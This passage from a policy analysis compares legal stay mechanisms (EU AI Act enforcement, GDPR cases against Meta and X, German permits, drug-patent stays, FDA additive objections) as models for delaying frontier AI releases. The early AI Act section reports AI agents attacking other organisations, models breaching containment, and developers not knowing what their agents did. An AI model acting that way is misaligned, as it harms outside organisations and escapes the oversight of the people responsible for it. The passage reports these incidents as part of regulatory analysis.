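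Sources disagree on whether the Act requires outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that it obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, concludes that the Act contains no such requirement. The commitment to outside testing comes from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Neither the Act nor the code gives the testers a veto.

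### What the Commission has done since August

So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Virkkunen said about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about security, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Some of the companies were Chinese.

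OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their agents' attacks on other organisations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, reportedly found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 November it sent both companies more questions. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

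The scientific panel met on 9 October to discuss the incidents, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the panel contributed questions to these requests. The companies had to say how often their models had breached containment, whether the breaches affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert, and the Commission has not announced an evaluation of a model or a measure under Article 93.

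Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will never use its stronger powers, and Virkkunen has said that investigations may follow. But in November the Commission was still gathering facts about the July attack, and that pace matters for anyone who wants a halt before a release. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* suggests that staffing is one reason, since only about 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety.

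### Meta's pause in 2024

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which data protection regulators have enforced since 2018, is more favorable to challengers. Anyone can complain to a national regulator about how a company uses their personal data, and a nonprofit can complain on their behalf. A complaint does not suspend anything by itself, but the regulator must look into it and can ban the use of the data, temporarily if necessary.

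In May 2024, Meta began telling European users that it would train its AI models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts from 26 June. Users could object by filling in a form. On 6 June, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints with regulators in 11 countries and asked them to use an urgent procedure. It argued that Meta needed each user's consent and had made objecting needlessly difficult.

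Eight days later, Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU. noyb's complaints were only part of the reason, because Meta had told European regulators about the plan in March and some already had doubts. But 11 complaints at once made it more likely that another regulator would act alone if the Irish one did nothing, which gave both Meta and the Irish regulator a reason to move quickly.

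Meta also held back its AI assistant, Meta AI, from the EU, saying that without local data it could only offer Europeans a second-rate product. The Irish regulator had asked it only to delay the training, so withholding the assistant was largely Meta's own decision. Meta launched the assistant in 41 European countries on 20 March 2025, about nine months after the pause. It had fewer features than the American version. Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data, so a launch was evidently possible without that data. Meta may have spent the nine months improving the product, or it may have hoped that the assistant's absence from Europe would put pressure on regulators.

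Meta began the training on 27 May 2025, 11 months later than planned. During the delay, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for an opinion on AI models. In December 2024 the board said that companies could sometimes train on personal data without consent if they had a legitimate interest and protected people's rights. Meta then gave users clearer notices, a simpler objection form and more time to object. It also took steps to remove identifying details from the training data, and agreed to report to the Irish regulator on how well its safeguards worked.

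Meta kept its basic plan and did not concede noyb's main demand, that it ask for consent first. The delay was long because regulators had to settle an open legal question. In Britain, where the regulator had also asked for a pause, Meta announced after only three months that it would go ahead with a simpler objection form.

### X's undertaking over Grok

The Irish regulator took a harder line with X, the social network, which had been using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. It said X had refused to stop or to postpone the next version of Grok. In August 2024 it used an emergency power for the first time, asking the Irish High Court for an order to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of the data.

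On 8 August, within days of the application, X promised the court that it would stop using EU users' posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. The promise became permanent on 4 September, and the court struck out the case. The regulator got a binding promise without having to prove a breach, but the promise covered only about 12 weeks of posts.

xAI, which develops Grok, still released Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after X gave its undertaking. The terms the regulator announced did not require anyone to withdraw a model already trained on the disputed posts. noyb thought the regulator had settled for too little and filed complaints against X in nine countries on 12 August. The regulator opened a formal inquiry into the training of Grok in April 2025, long after the court dispute ended.

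Google's chatbot Bard is a clearer case of a delayed release. In June 2023, Google was about to launch Bard in the EU when the Irish regulator said it had not received the privacy assessment it needed. The regulator issued no order, but Google waited about a month and launched on 13 July, after giving users more information and more control over their data. It also agreed to send the regulator a review three months later. Google presumably preferred a short delay to the risk of a ban soon after launch.

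Italy's regulator issued an order against ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after the chatbot's release. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

### The Cologne ruling

The German consumer group Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction to stop Meta from starting AI training. The court heard the case on 22 May 2025 and refused the injunction the next day, four days before the training was due to begin.

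The group's first main argument was that Meta had no sufficient interest under the GDPR in using the posts without consent. On a preliminary review, the court disagreed. It accepted that a model needs large amounts of data, that Meta would use only public posts, and that users could object or make their posts private. The group's second main argument relied on the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine a user's data from different services. The court thought that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set was not combining data in this sense, because Meta was not linking posts from the two services to the same person.

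The group could not appeal, so the case did not delay Meta. The court based much of its reasoning on Meta's safeguards, some of which had been improved during talks with the Irish regulator, and noted that the regulator had reached a similar view. The concessions Meta made to end its earlier dispute therefore helped it win this case. A frontier developer that had agreed a set of tests with a government body would probably try the same defence against an outside challenger.

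A Dutch foundation asked a court in Schleswig to stop the same training after it had started. In August 2025, the court refused because the foundation had waited too long for its case to count as urgent.

The regulators in these cases could act because the companies were using personal data, and none of the cases depended on whether a model was dangerous. A challenger with evidence that a model helps people build weapons would have to find a privacy breach to use the same law. A developer could also avoid some privacy objections by leaving Europeans' data out of training, as Meta did with the assistant it launched in March 2025, but removing a dangerous capability is much harder.

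### Objections that suspend German permits

German administrative law comes closer to an automatic stay than anything in the AI Act or the GDPR. Under section 80 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, an objection to an official decision, or a lawsuit to annul it, normally suspends the decision. This includes permits, so if a neighbour objects to a factory's permit, the owner normally cannot use it until the dispute is over.

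Some rules protect against abuse. The challenger usually has only a month to object after being notified and must claim that the permit infringes its own rights, though recognised environmental groups are often exempt from the latter requirement. If a court rejects the lawsuit, the suspension ends a few months later even if the challenger appeals. But the challenger does not have to post a bond and generally does not owe the permit holder damages for the delay, so even a weak objection can give it considerable leverage over the permit holder.

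German lawmakers have responded by removing the automatic suspension where they think delay does too much harm. Since 1998, a neighbour's objection to a building permit has not stopped construction. In 2020, lawmakers made a similar exception for onshore wind turbines more than 50 metres tall. In other cases, an authority can order that a permit take effect immediately if the public interest or a party's overriding interest requires it, but must give specific written reasons.

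A challenger can then ask a court to restore the suspension. This stay is discretionary because the court considers who is likely to win and weighs each side's interests. In February 2020, the environmental group Grüne Liga used this procedure against Tesla, which had permission to clear a pine forest near Berlin for a car factory. An appeals court stopped the felling on 15 February because Tesla could have finished it within days, before the judges had considered the case. They rejected the group's request on 20 February, and the felling resumed. The court used a short stay to prevent an irreversible act, and publishing a model's weights would also be irreversible.

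The German rule cannot delay a frontier model's release, because the AI Act does not require the Commission or any German authority to approve the model before release. As in the United States, a challenger would have no permit to suspend.

At present, the rule would help the developer more. If a German authority ordered a company to take an AI product off the market, the company's own objection would suspend the order, and the company could keep selling the product during the dispute, unless a statute or the authority had made the order effective immediately.

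Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, suing over an EU decision does not suspend it. A developer that wanted to keep a model on sale despite a Commission restriction would have to ask the EU's General Court for interim relief, and show that it had a plausible case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The court would also weigh the interests on each side. If the EU one day required a licence for frontier models and the Commission granted it, the same article would leave the licence in force during a challenger's lawsuit. Lawmakers who wanted an objection to stop a release would therefore have to write that into the licensing law.

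## The 30-month stay in drug patent disputes

American drug law already has an automatic stay that one company can trigger against another's product. Since 1984, a brand-name drug company that sues a generic competitor over a patent has usually been able to delay the competitor's approval for up to 30 months, without first convincing a judge that it has a good case. The stay protects patents and is unrelated to the generic's safety. It is relevant to AI because researchers have had four decades to study how companies use it.

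### How a lawsuit holds up an approval

Generic drugs are copies with the same active ingredient as a branded drug. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, named after its sponsors, lets their makers rely on the original company's clinical trials instead of repeating them, but the FDA still has to approve each generic. The act also created a procedure for fighting out patent disputes before the generic goes on sale:

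1. The brand-name company tells the FDA which patents cover its drug, and the FDA lists them in a register called the Orange Book.
2. A generic maker applies for approval. If it wants to start selling before a listed patent expires, it must certify that the patent is invalid or that its product does not infringe it, and notify the brand-name company.
3. The brand-name company has 45 days from that notice to sue for patent infringement.
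4. If it sues in time, the FDA cannot give final approval until the patent expires, a court rules for the generic maker, or 30 months have passed since the notice, whichever comes first.

If the brand-name company does not sue within the 45 days, the FDA can approve the generic as soon as it finishes its review. The stay can last up to a year longer than usual when the drug contains a new active ingredient and the generic maker applies as early as the law allows.

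| Setting | The Hatch-Waxman stay |
|---|---|
| Who may trigger it | The brand-name company or patent owner, by suing within 45 days |
| What they must show | Nothing beyond a listed patent and a lawsuit |
| Automatic? | Yes |
| How long it lasts | Usually up to 30 months |
| Who can override it | The judge in the patent case, if one side is dragging out the lawsuit |
| Who pays if the challenge fails | The generic maker and drug buyers carry the cost of the delay |

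A company that relies on the stay does not have to meet the four-part test that Otsuka had to meet against Hetero, and it posts no bond. If it loses, it generally owes the generic maker nothing for the lost sales. Canada has a similar 24-month stay, but a brand-name company that loses there must compensate the generic maker for the delay. Since 2017, Canadian law has let a company give up the stay to avoid that liability.

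Courts can lift the stay only in narrow circumstances. Fish & Richardson's *Court declines to lift 30-month stay to prevent alleged unfair competitive advantage* describes a Delaware case in which the court refused to lift the stay even though Hopewell, the first generic maker to apply, risked losing its lead to a later applicant.

### The Federal Trade Commission's 2002 study

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, demanded records from brand-name and generic companies to find out how they were using the act. The FTC's *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration* (2002) covers 104 drugs for which a generic maker first challenged a listed patent between 1992 and 2000. For 75 of these drugs, the brand-name company sued the first challenger.

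By June 2002, disputes over 40 drugs had ended without a settlement, and generic makers had won the disputes over 29 of them (73%). In four of those, the brand-name company abandoned its case, and in the other 25 a court found the patent invalid or not infringed. So in most of these disputes, a brand-name company could invoke the stay for a claim that failed. The success rate for all the lawsuits may have been different, because companies settled many of them and the brand-name companies may have had stronger patents in those.

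The stay did less harm than one would expect from the win rate, because the FDA was reviewing the generic at the same time. When nobody sued, the FDA took about 25.5 months on average to approve a generic. District courts took almost exactly as long to decide a patent case. The FTC therefore thought a single stay was unlikely to delay a generic much. An AI developer would have no approval to wait for, so if it was ready to launch, each week of a stay would delay the release by a week.

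The FTC was more concerned about companies that obtained several stays against the same generic. At the time, a brand-name company could list a new patent after a generic maker had applied. The generic maker then had to file a new certification, and the brand-name company could sue again and get another 30 months. Companies had done this with eight of the 104 drugs, mostly since 1998, and the extra stays delayed approval by another 4 to 40 months. Courts had ruled on the later patents for four of the eight drugs, and in every case found the patent invalid or not infringed.

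### Five stays on Paxil

GlaxoSmithKline obtained the most stays for Paxil, an antidepressant with net sales of over $1 billion a year. The patent on its active ingredient had expired before the FDA approved the drug in 1992. When the generic maker Apotex applied in March 1998, the only listed patent covered a water-containing crystalline form of the ingredient. GlaxoSmithKline sued over it and got a stay that would have run out around November 2000.

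GlaxoSmithKline then listed nine more patents and sued Apotex over four of them. Each of the four lawsuits brought another stay. The five stays overlapped, but together they blocked approval for about 65 months.

Apotex launched its generic in September 2003, nearly three years after the first stay would have ended. The extra stays may explain only about six months of that delay, because Apotex did not win its case over the original patent until March 2003, and generic makers rarely launch before winning in court, even when the FDA would let them.

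Bristol-Myers Squibb disrupted the launch of generic versions of BuSpar, its anti-anxiety drug, with a single late patent. It submitted the patent for listing in November 2000, just as the last of the old ones was expiring. A judge ordered it to withdraw the listing, and a generic reached the market in the spring of 2001. That autumn an appeals court held that the act gave generic makers no right to challenge a listing this way, so the next generic maker in this position would have had to fight the whole patent case.

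The FTC (2003) accused Bristol-Myers Squibb of forcing consumers to overpay by hundreds of millions of dollars for BuSpar and two cancer drugs. The company settled that year and gave up the 30-month stay for any patent it listed after a generic maker had applied for approval.

Congress made a similar change for the whole industry in December 2003. As the law firm Finnegan explains, a patent no longer triggers a stay if the brand-name company lists it after a generic maker applies. The brand-name company can still sue over that patent, but it has to ask for a preliminary injunction to keep the generic off the market in the meantime. Congress also let a generic maker that is sued ask the court to order the listing corrected or removed.

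The brand-name industry's trade association said more than one stay was still possible in some cases, according to Pink Sheet's *Waxman/Hatch Reforms Still Allow Multiple 30-Month Stays, PhRMA Says*. For example, a generic maker might at first agree to wait for a patent to expire and later decide to challenge it, which can start a new 30-month stay. But brand-name companies could no longer extend a stay by listing new patents, as Paxil's maker had done.

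### How much of the delay comes from the stay

A single stay often ends long before the generic launches. *The timing of 30-month stay expirations and generic entry* (Kannappan et al., 2021) followed 46 drugs from the first patent challenge to the first generic launch. The median gap between the end of the stay and the launch was 3.2 years. The researchers concluded that the stay was unlikely to delay generics directly, and that starting patent litigation earlier would do more to bring launches forward.

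Generic makers wait mainly because they could owe enormous damages if they launch and then lose the patent case. A generic sells for much less than the brand, so the brand-name company's lost profits usually far exceed what the generic maker earned. Apotex took this risk with the blood thinner Plavix in August 2006 and sold its version for about three weeks before a judge stopped it. The courts upheld the patent, and Apotex had to pay $442 million in damages.

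Patents can therefore cause long delays even without the stay. Gupta (2024) estimated that uncertainty about the scope and validity of patents extended companies' monopolies on new drugs approved between 1985 and 2010 by an average of three years per drug, or 22% of the typical monopoly. This estimate is causal, but it covers patenting in general, and the stay is only one way a doubtful patent can delay a competitor.

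Kannappan and colleagues' study of 46 drugs does not prove that the stay is harmless. The stay may have been the last obstacle in a minority of cases, which a median would not show. The study also records only the timing of events, so it cannot show how the stay affects negotiations. A generic maker that knows it cannot launch for 30 months may accept a worse settlement than one that could launch next week.

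Even a short delay can be expensive when a drug sells well. In *Estimating Costs of Market Exclusivity Extensions for 4 Top-Selling Prescription Drugs*, Hong, Tu and colleagues looked at drugs whose generics arrived 7 to 13 months after the key patents had expired. They estimated that the delays cost American patients and insurers roughly $3.5 billion in total.

Patent challenges are also routine for successful drugs. According to *Continuing trends in U.S. brand-name and generic drug competition*, 93% of the larger-selling drugs that first faced generic competition between 2017 and 2019 had faced at least one patent challenge, on average six years after the brand's launch. A brand-name company can therefore expect a challenge and prepare its patents and lawsuit years ahead, whereas an AI developer might learn of a safety challenge only days before a launch.

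### Paying the generic maker to wait

Brand-name drug companies have often settled patent lawsuits by paying the generic maker they sued to stay off the market for a while. This reverses the usual settlement, in which the defendant pays the plaintiff. Of the 20 final settlements with first challengers in the FTC's 2002 study, nine included a payment to the generic maker.

Both companies can gain from this because generic competition cuts prices so sharply. Abbott, for example, expected a generic version of Hytrin, its drug for high blood pressure and enlarged prostates, to cost it over $185 million in sales in the first six months. According to the FTC, Abbott paid the generic's maker, Geneva Pharmaceuticals, about $4.5 million a month not to launch, or $27 million over the same six months. Patients and insurers kept paying the higher price.

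Bristol-Myers Squibb made a similar deal over BuSpar years before it listed the late patent. According to the FTC's *Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2003), the company paid a would-be competitor $72.5 million, and the competitor dropped its patent challenge and agreed to wait for the patent to expire.

These brand-name companies would rather have the delay than a payment, unlike a rival that files an objection in order to be paid to withdraw it. A leading AI company might make the same choice if a competitor's model threatened enough of its revenue.

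In 2010, the FTC estimated that these settlements cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year. It had compared settlements from the previous six years and found that those with a payment kept the generic out nearly 17 months longer on average than those without one. The estimate assumes that settlements without payments show roughly when generics would otherwise have arrived. If brand-name companies made payments mostly over drugs with stronger patents, some of the 17-month delay would have happened anyway. But a company with a strong patent has less reason to pay, so the estimate could also be too low.

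The Supreme Court ruled on such payments in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), a case about AndroGel, a testosterone gel sold by Solvay. Solvay had sued the generic maker Actavis, and the FDA approved Actavis's version 30 months later. The stay was over, but in 2006 Actavis agreed not to launch until August 2015, 65 months before Solvay's patent expired, and to promote AndroGel to urologists. Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The FTC argued that the promotional work was worth far less and that Solvay was really paying for the delay.

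The lower courts had dismissed the FTC's case because the deal let Actavis launch before the patent expired, and a valid patent would have entitled Solvay to keep it out until then. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to three. It reasoned that the patent might not be valid, and that a large payment with no good explanation suggests the brand-name company doubts it would win. The Court declined to presume that all such payments are illegal, so the FTC has to prove the harm in each case. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that a patent holder should be free to settle on any terms within the patent's limits and that the ruling would discourage settlements.

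Settlements with large cash payments became much rarer after the ruling. Brand-name companies can still compensate a generic maker in less obvious ways, such as by promising not to sell their own cheap version of the drug.

The generic industry maintains that settlements benefit patients. In a study for its trade association, the IQVIA Institute (2025) identified 84 drugs that had settlements since *Actavis* and early or timely generic entry. It found that their generics could launch an average of 64 months before patent expiry. This comparison favours settlements because it assumes that, without one, the generic would have waited for the last disputed patent to expire, although generic makers won most of the decided cases in the FTC's study. The sample also favours settlements that turned out well, because it includes only drugs with early or timely entry.

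### The first generic's 180 days

The settlement between Abbott and Geneva also kept other generic makers out, because of a different part of the Hatch-Waxman Act. To reward companies for taking on the cost and risk of a patent fight, Congress gave the first generic maker to challenge a listed patent 180 days as the only approved challenger. At the time, that period began only when the first challenger started selling its generic or a court ruled against the patent, and the FDA could not approve later challengers until the period ended. It was unlikely to start as long as Geneva did not launch.

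The 180-day exclusivity causes delays that can be mistaken for effects of the stay. The stay holds up one applicant and normally ends after 30 months, while the exclusivity can hold up every later applicant, and before 2003 it could do so for as long as the first applicant chose to wait. When brand-name companies did not sue, first generic makers launched soon after approval and the exclusivity caused no unusual delay. Unusual delays came mostly from settlements. When the companies signed them, 14 of the 20 final settlements in the FTC's study had the potential to delay the start of the 180 days.

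In 2003, Congress listed circumstances in which the first generic maker forfeits its exclusivity, such as waiting too long to launch. The FDA describes these forfeiture rules and the limit on repeated stays as responses to the FTC's study. The forfeiture rules did not solve the whole problem, and an FDA report on first generics approved between 2010 and 2017 suggested that Congress might need to revisit the 180-day exclusivity period. In 2019, the House Energy and Commerce Committee backed a bill to stop a first applicant that lacked final approval from blocking others that were ready.

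The reward seems to attract challenges. *Market Exclusivity Length for Drugs with New Generic or Biosimilar Competition, 2012-2018* reports that brand-name drugs had a median of 14.1 years without generic competition when the first generic received 180 days of exclusivity, and 15.9 years when it did not. Generic makers may have challenged the drugs with the weakest patents, so the exclusivity may explain only part of the difference.

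### Biological drugs

Congress left the automatic stay out of the Biologics Price Competition and Innovation Act, which created an approval route for copies of biological drugs in 2010. These drugs include many treatments for cancer and arthritis. Manufacturers produce them in living cells, so competitors can make only close copies, called biosimilars. The Act sets out a process for the brand-name company and the biosimilar maker to exchange patent information, and it requires the biosimilar maker to give 180 days' notice before it starts selling. To block the launch over a patent, the brand-name company must persuade a judge to grant an injunction.

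Biological drugs have nevertheless kept their monopolies for longer. The same study found a median of 21.5 years for them and 14.4 years for conventional drugs, although only four of the drugs studied were biological. Removing the stay cannot have caused this difference. The 2010 act bars the FDA from approving a biosimilar until 12 years after the original was approved, biosimilars are harder to develop, and before 2010 most of them had no practical route to approval.

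A brand-name company may be able to delay a competitor without the stay, as AbbVie did with its arthritis drug Humira. The FDA approved Amgen's biosimilar in September 2016. AbbVie had obtained more than 100 patents on Humira and sued Amgen over ten of them. A year later Amgen settled and agreed not to launch in the United States until January 2023. American patients waited more than six years after FDA approval for the biosimilar, though no automatic stay applied and AbbVie had won no injunction.

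Biological drugs have no 30-month stay to dispute, so antitrust cases over them have concentrated on how companies build up their patents. In summer 2026, the FTC filed briefs in lawsuits over Stelara, an immune-system drug, and Enbrel, an arthritis drug, according to Skadden's *Navigating The Evolving Pharmaceutical Landscape Of FDA Regulation* (2026). The plaintiffs in both cases object to a company acquiring patent rights from others and using them against biosimilar makers. In the Enbrel case, the FTC argued that buying a patent application is not exempt from antitrust law just because the Patent Office has not yet granted the patent.

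### Patents that do not belong on the list

Because a brand-name company needs a listed patent to trigger the stay, it has a reason to list patents that do not qualify. The FDA does not check the listings, saying it lacks the expertise and resources. If someone disputes a listing, the FDA asks the company to confirm it and changes it only if the company agrees. Noonan (2025), in *The Federal Trade Commission's Newest Campaign*, describes the FTC's recent challenges to listings as a follow-up to its long fight against brand-name companies paying generic makers to delay competing drugs.

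Many of the disputed listings are for inhalers. The active ingredients are often decades old, but companies keep patenting new parts of the device. In November 2023, the FTC sent warning letters to several companies about patents on inhalers and other products. More than 40 of those patents were for Teva's inhalers, according to OINDPnews' *FTC tells court hearing Teva's patent infringement case against Amneal* (2024).

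Teva was already suing Amneal, which wanted to sell a generic version of the asthma inhaler ProAir HFA, over some of its patents. Amneal used the right Congress had created in 2003 to ask the court to order Teva to take five patents off the list. The five patents covered parts such as the dose counter, which shows how many puffs are left, and did not claim albuterol sulfate, the active ingredient. In June 2024, the judge ordered Teva to remove them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Only Drugs Allowed*.

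The Federal Circuit upheld that order in December 2024. According to OINDPnews' *Appeals court upholds ruling requiring delisting of Teva ProAir HFA device patents* (2024), the court held that a patent belongs on the list only if it claims the drug's active ingredient. Teva can still sue over a dose counter that copies its own, but that suit would not trigger an automatic stay.

In March 2025, the Federal Circuit refused to keep the order on hold while Teva considered going to the Supreme Court (Bloomberg Law's *Teva Eyes High Court as Drug-Patent Listings Face Scrutiny*). The two companies settled that July, which ended the expected appeal (Bolger, 2025, in *Teva draws line under asthma inhaler feud with US rival*). By December, two years after the FTC's letters, Teva had asked the FDA to remove more than 200 listings for asthma, diabetes and lung disease drugs (Borter, 2025, in *Teva to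 Have 'Improper Patent Listings' Removed After Probe*).

The FDA still does not check whether the patents that companies list are eligible for listing. In June 2026 it published draft guidance on the forms companies use to submit patents, but Mondaq's *FDA Issues New Guidance For Submitting Patent Information* (2026) notes that the draft does not address eligibility. A generic maker can ask a court to remove a listing only after the brand-name company has sued it, and by then the stay has usually begun.

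## Safety objections and petitions at the Food and Drug Administration

Anyone can also trigger an automatic stay at the FDA on safety grounds by filing a proper objection to a newly approved colour additive, which suspends the approval. For other food additives, such as sweeteners, the FDA decides whether to suspend an approval while it considers an objection. Outsiders can also petition the agency to hold back a generic drug. These petitions did not legally suspend the approval process, but brand-name companies still used them to delay competitors, and Congress tightened the rules in 2007.

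### Objecting to a new additive

A company that wants to put a new additive in food must send safety studies to the FDA. If the agency finds a reasonable certainty that the additive will do no harm, it publishes an order allowing its use. Anyone "adversely affected" by the order then has 30 days to object.

Whether an objection stays an FDA order depends on the type of additive. Under section 701(e)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, filing objections to an order on colours "shall operate to stay" the contested provisions until the FDA has taken final action on the objections. For other food additives, the order takes effect on publication, and the FDA "may" stay it if someone asks for a hearing.

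Under the FDA's *Listing of Color Additives Exempt From Certification; Soy Leghemoglobin* (2019), an objector must number each objection separately and identify the exact provision it opposes. An objector that wants a hearing must also request one and include a detailed description and analysis of the facts it would present.

The FDA grants a hearing only if there is a genuine and substantial dispute of fact, specific and reliable evidence could resolve it, and the answer could change the agency's decision. Disagreements over law or policy do not qualify. Courts sometimes review the agency's refusals to hold a hearing. In *Marshall Minerals Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, an appeals court ordered the agency to hold a hearing it had denied to a company seeking approval for its own additive.

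An objector who leaves out the supporting evidence gives up the right to a hearing, but the objection can still temporarily stop a colour additive. A temporary stop is therefore much easier to get than a hearing on whether the additive is safe.

### Soy leghemoglobin and other colours

Soy leghemoglobin is the iron-containing protein that makes the plant-based Impossible Burger look like raw beef. The FDA approved it as a colour additive on 1 August 2019, effective 4 September. On 3 September, the last day for objections, the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, filed six and requested a hearing on each. The filing automatically stayed the approval.

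The FDA rejected all six objections and lifted the stay on 19 December, so the approval took effect 106 days late. Several of the objections were weak. For example, the group wanted tests on the raw product, but Impossible Foods had used the raw ingredient in its safety studies. The group also worried about pesticides on genetically engineered soybeans, although the company makes the protein with engineered yeast in vats.

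In a more substantial objection, the group cited an online report that rats fed the protein for 28 days showed changes in their blood, and argued for a 90-day study. The FDA replied that the changes were within the normal range, did not increase with the dose and did not appear in both sexes. It also thought a longer study would add nothing, because the proteins broke down within two minutes in simulated stomach fluid. The group sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the approval in 2021.

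The stay seems to have done little to delay the burger. Impossible Foods began selling it raw in Californian supermarkets on 20 September 2019, about two weeks into the stay. The company's legal basis for doing so is unclear. A stay on an AI release would be just as easy to overlook unless someone announced it promptly and enforced it.

An objection can cause a longer delay with even less evidence. In 2005, the FDA approved a red colouring made from lycopene, a pigment in tomatoes. According to FDA (2006), one objection was based on an allergy to tomato lycopene but included no evidence that called the colouring's safety into question. Another submission asked the agency to cover lycopene from other plants, such as watermelon, which were outside the scope of the application. The approval should have taken effect on 26 August 2005, but the FDA did not answer the objections until 24 February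 2006, six months later.

Two more colours went on hold in March 2026. One is beetroot red, which the Israeli company Phytolon makes with genetically engineered yeast. The other is spirulina extract, a blue colouring from algae that was already legal in some foods and that the FDA had just approved for many more. A single objector stopped each approval. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the law required the delay and the FDA still considers beetroot red safe. The agency had not yet decided whether every point in the submission counted as an objection. By mid-August, almost five months later, the FDA does not appear to have set a new date for either colour.

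Two objections delayed the FDA's approvals of beetroot red and spirulina as colourings. The campaign group GMO/Toxin Free USA objects to companies describing beetroot red as natural, and also argues that leftover yeast proteins could trigger allergies. In BakeryandSnacks' *FDA delays beetroot red and spirulina color approvals* (2026), a scientist at Consumer Reports raised a similar concern about unfamiliar proteins. The objection to spirulina, from a company called Obelisk Tech Systems, is less about the product itself. Obelisk argues that the FDA should have analysed the country's burden of chronic disease before it expanded the use of any colour additive.

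An automatic stay can also suspend a safety measure. According to FDA (2026), the spirulina order would have lowered the permitted levels of lead, arsenic and mercury in the extract and set a limit for cadmium. The objection delayed those limits along with the wider use. Manufacturers can use the same rule to resist a ban. The FDA's revocation of its approval for Orange B, a dye for sausage casings, was due to take effect on 8 September 2026 unless a proper objection stayed it (Food Ingredients First, *US FDA removes Orange B authorization, targets Citrus Red No. 2*, 2026). To avoid this problem, a stay law for AI would have to cover only steps that make a model more widely available or weaken its safeguards.

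The law limits the stay to the provisions an objector contests. In 1995, a manufacturer of colour additives objected to a purity limit and a labelling requirement in an order on astaxanthin, which fish farmers feed to salmon to make their flesh pink. FDA (1995) stayed only the two paragraphs containing those provisions. An AI stay could similarly hold back one feature, such as a model's ability to run code on its own, while the rest of the release went ahead.

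### Aspartame and the discretionary stay

The sweetener aspartame, sold as NutraSweet, shows how the discretionary rule for other food additives can work. G.D. Searle, the drug company that developed it, applied in February 1973 to use it in all foods. On 26 July 1974 the FDA approved it for dry foods only.

Two parties objected in August. John Olney, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, had linked aspartame to brain lesions in mice. He argued that aspartic acid, one of aspartame's two main components, could endanger infants and children. James Turner, a consumer lawyer, filed jointly with a group called Label, Inc. According to OpenJurist's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young*, Turner feared that the other component, phenylalanine, could cause intellectual disability. The FDA agreed to a hearing, and the parties later chose a board of three outside scientists instead of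 the usual administrative judge.

The FDA did not stay the approval when it received these objections. Its food bureau reviewed them and concluded that the approved uses were safe. Some people questioned whether the agency could lawfully leave an approval in force after scientific evidence raised doubts about it, according to LegiStorm's *Regulation of the Food Additive Aspartame* (1976), a summary of a report by Congress's audit office.

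A separate investigation into Searle changed the FDA's mind. In July 1975, the agency set up a task force to examine the company's animal studies on seven products, including aspartame. The task force found some of the studies questionable, and the FDA stayed the approval in December. GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987) attributes the stay to these findings. Its chronology puts the stay about 16 months after the objections, although a 1987 news report gives the impression that it came soon after them.

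The problems with the data also postponed the scientists' hearing. From 1977 to 1979, the FDA and a group of university pathologists checked 15 aspartame studies, including the seven that mattered most to the approval. The pathologists reviewed 12 of the 15 and found many minor discrepancies but few, if any, that would significantly change the results. In March 1979, the FDA concluded that it could rely on the studies.

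The board held its hearing in January 1980 and gave its decision that October. It rejected the claim that aspartame caused brain damage, but thought Searle's studies had not conclusively ruled out that it caused brain tumours. It revoked the approval pending further research.

A panel of agency scientists and a lawyer advised the FDA's commissioner, who could overrule the board. Three of the five panel members who considered the tumour question agreed with the board that the studies were inconclusive. The commissioner nevertheless approved aspartame again in July 1981 because he was reasonably certain that it did not cause tumours. The GAO found no evidence that anyone had pressured him.

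| Period | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 to December 1975 | 17 months | The approval was in force despite the objections |
| December 1975 to March 1979 | 39 months | The FDA stayed the approval and checked Searle's studies |
| March 1979 to July 1981 | 28 months | The stay continued while the board and the commissioner dealt with the objections |

The stay lasted about 67 months, and doubts about Searle's data account for the first 39. The objections account for most of the rest, but the two causes are hard to separate completely. The board could probably have met years earlier if the data had been sound, and aspartame might have remained legal in the meantime because the FDA had not thought the objections alone justified a stay. The board's decision also depended on how much Searle's studies could prove.

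Under the rule for colours, the objections would have stopped aspartame in August 1974. The difference between the rules was clear again in 1983, when the FDA approved aspartame for fizzy drinks. Turner and others objected and asked for a stay and a hearing. The agency refused both, and in 1985 a federal appeals court upheld its refusal to hold a hearing.

The aspartame case supports giving an official discretion over AI stays, because the official can respond to a problem the challenger never raised. Developers run many of the safety tests on their own models, as Searle did on its sweetener. An investigation that found those tests unreliable could justify a stay even if the original complaint was weak. But the case also shows that a stay without a deadline can last for years, since Searle waited more than three years for reviewers to conclude that its studies were good enough.

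### How petitions delayed generic drugs

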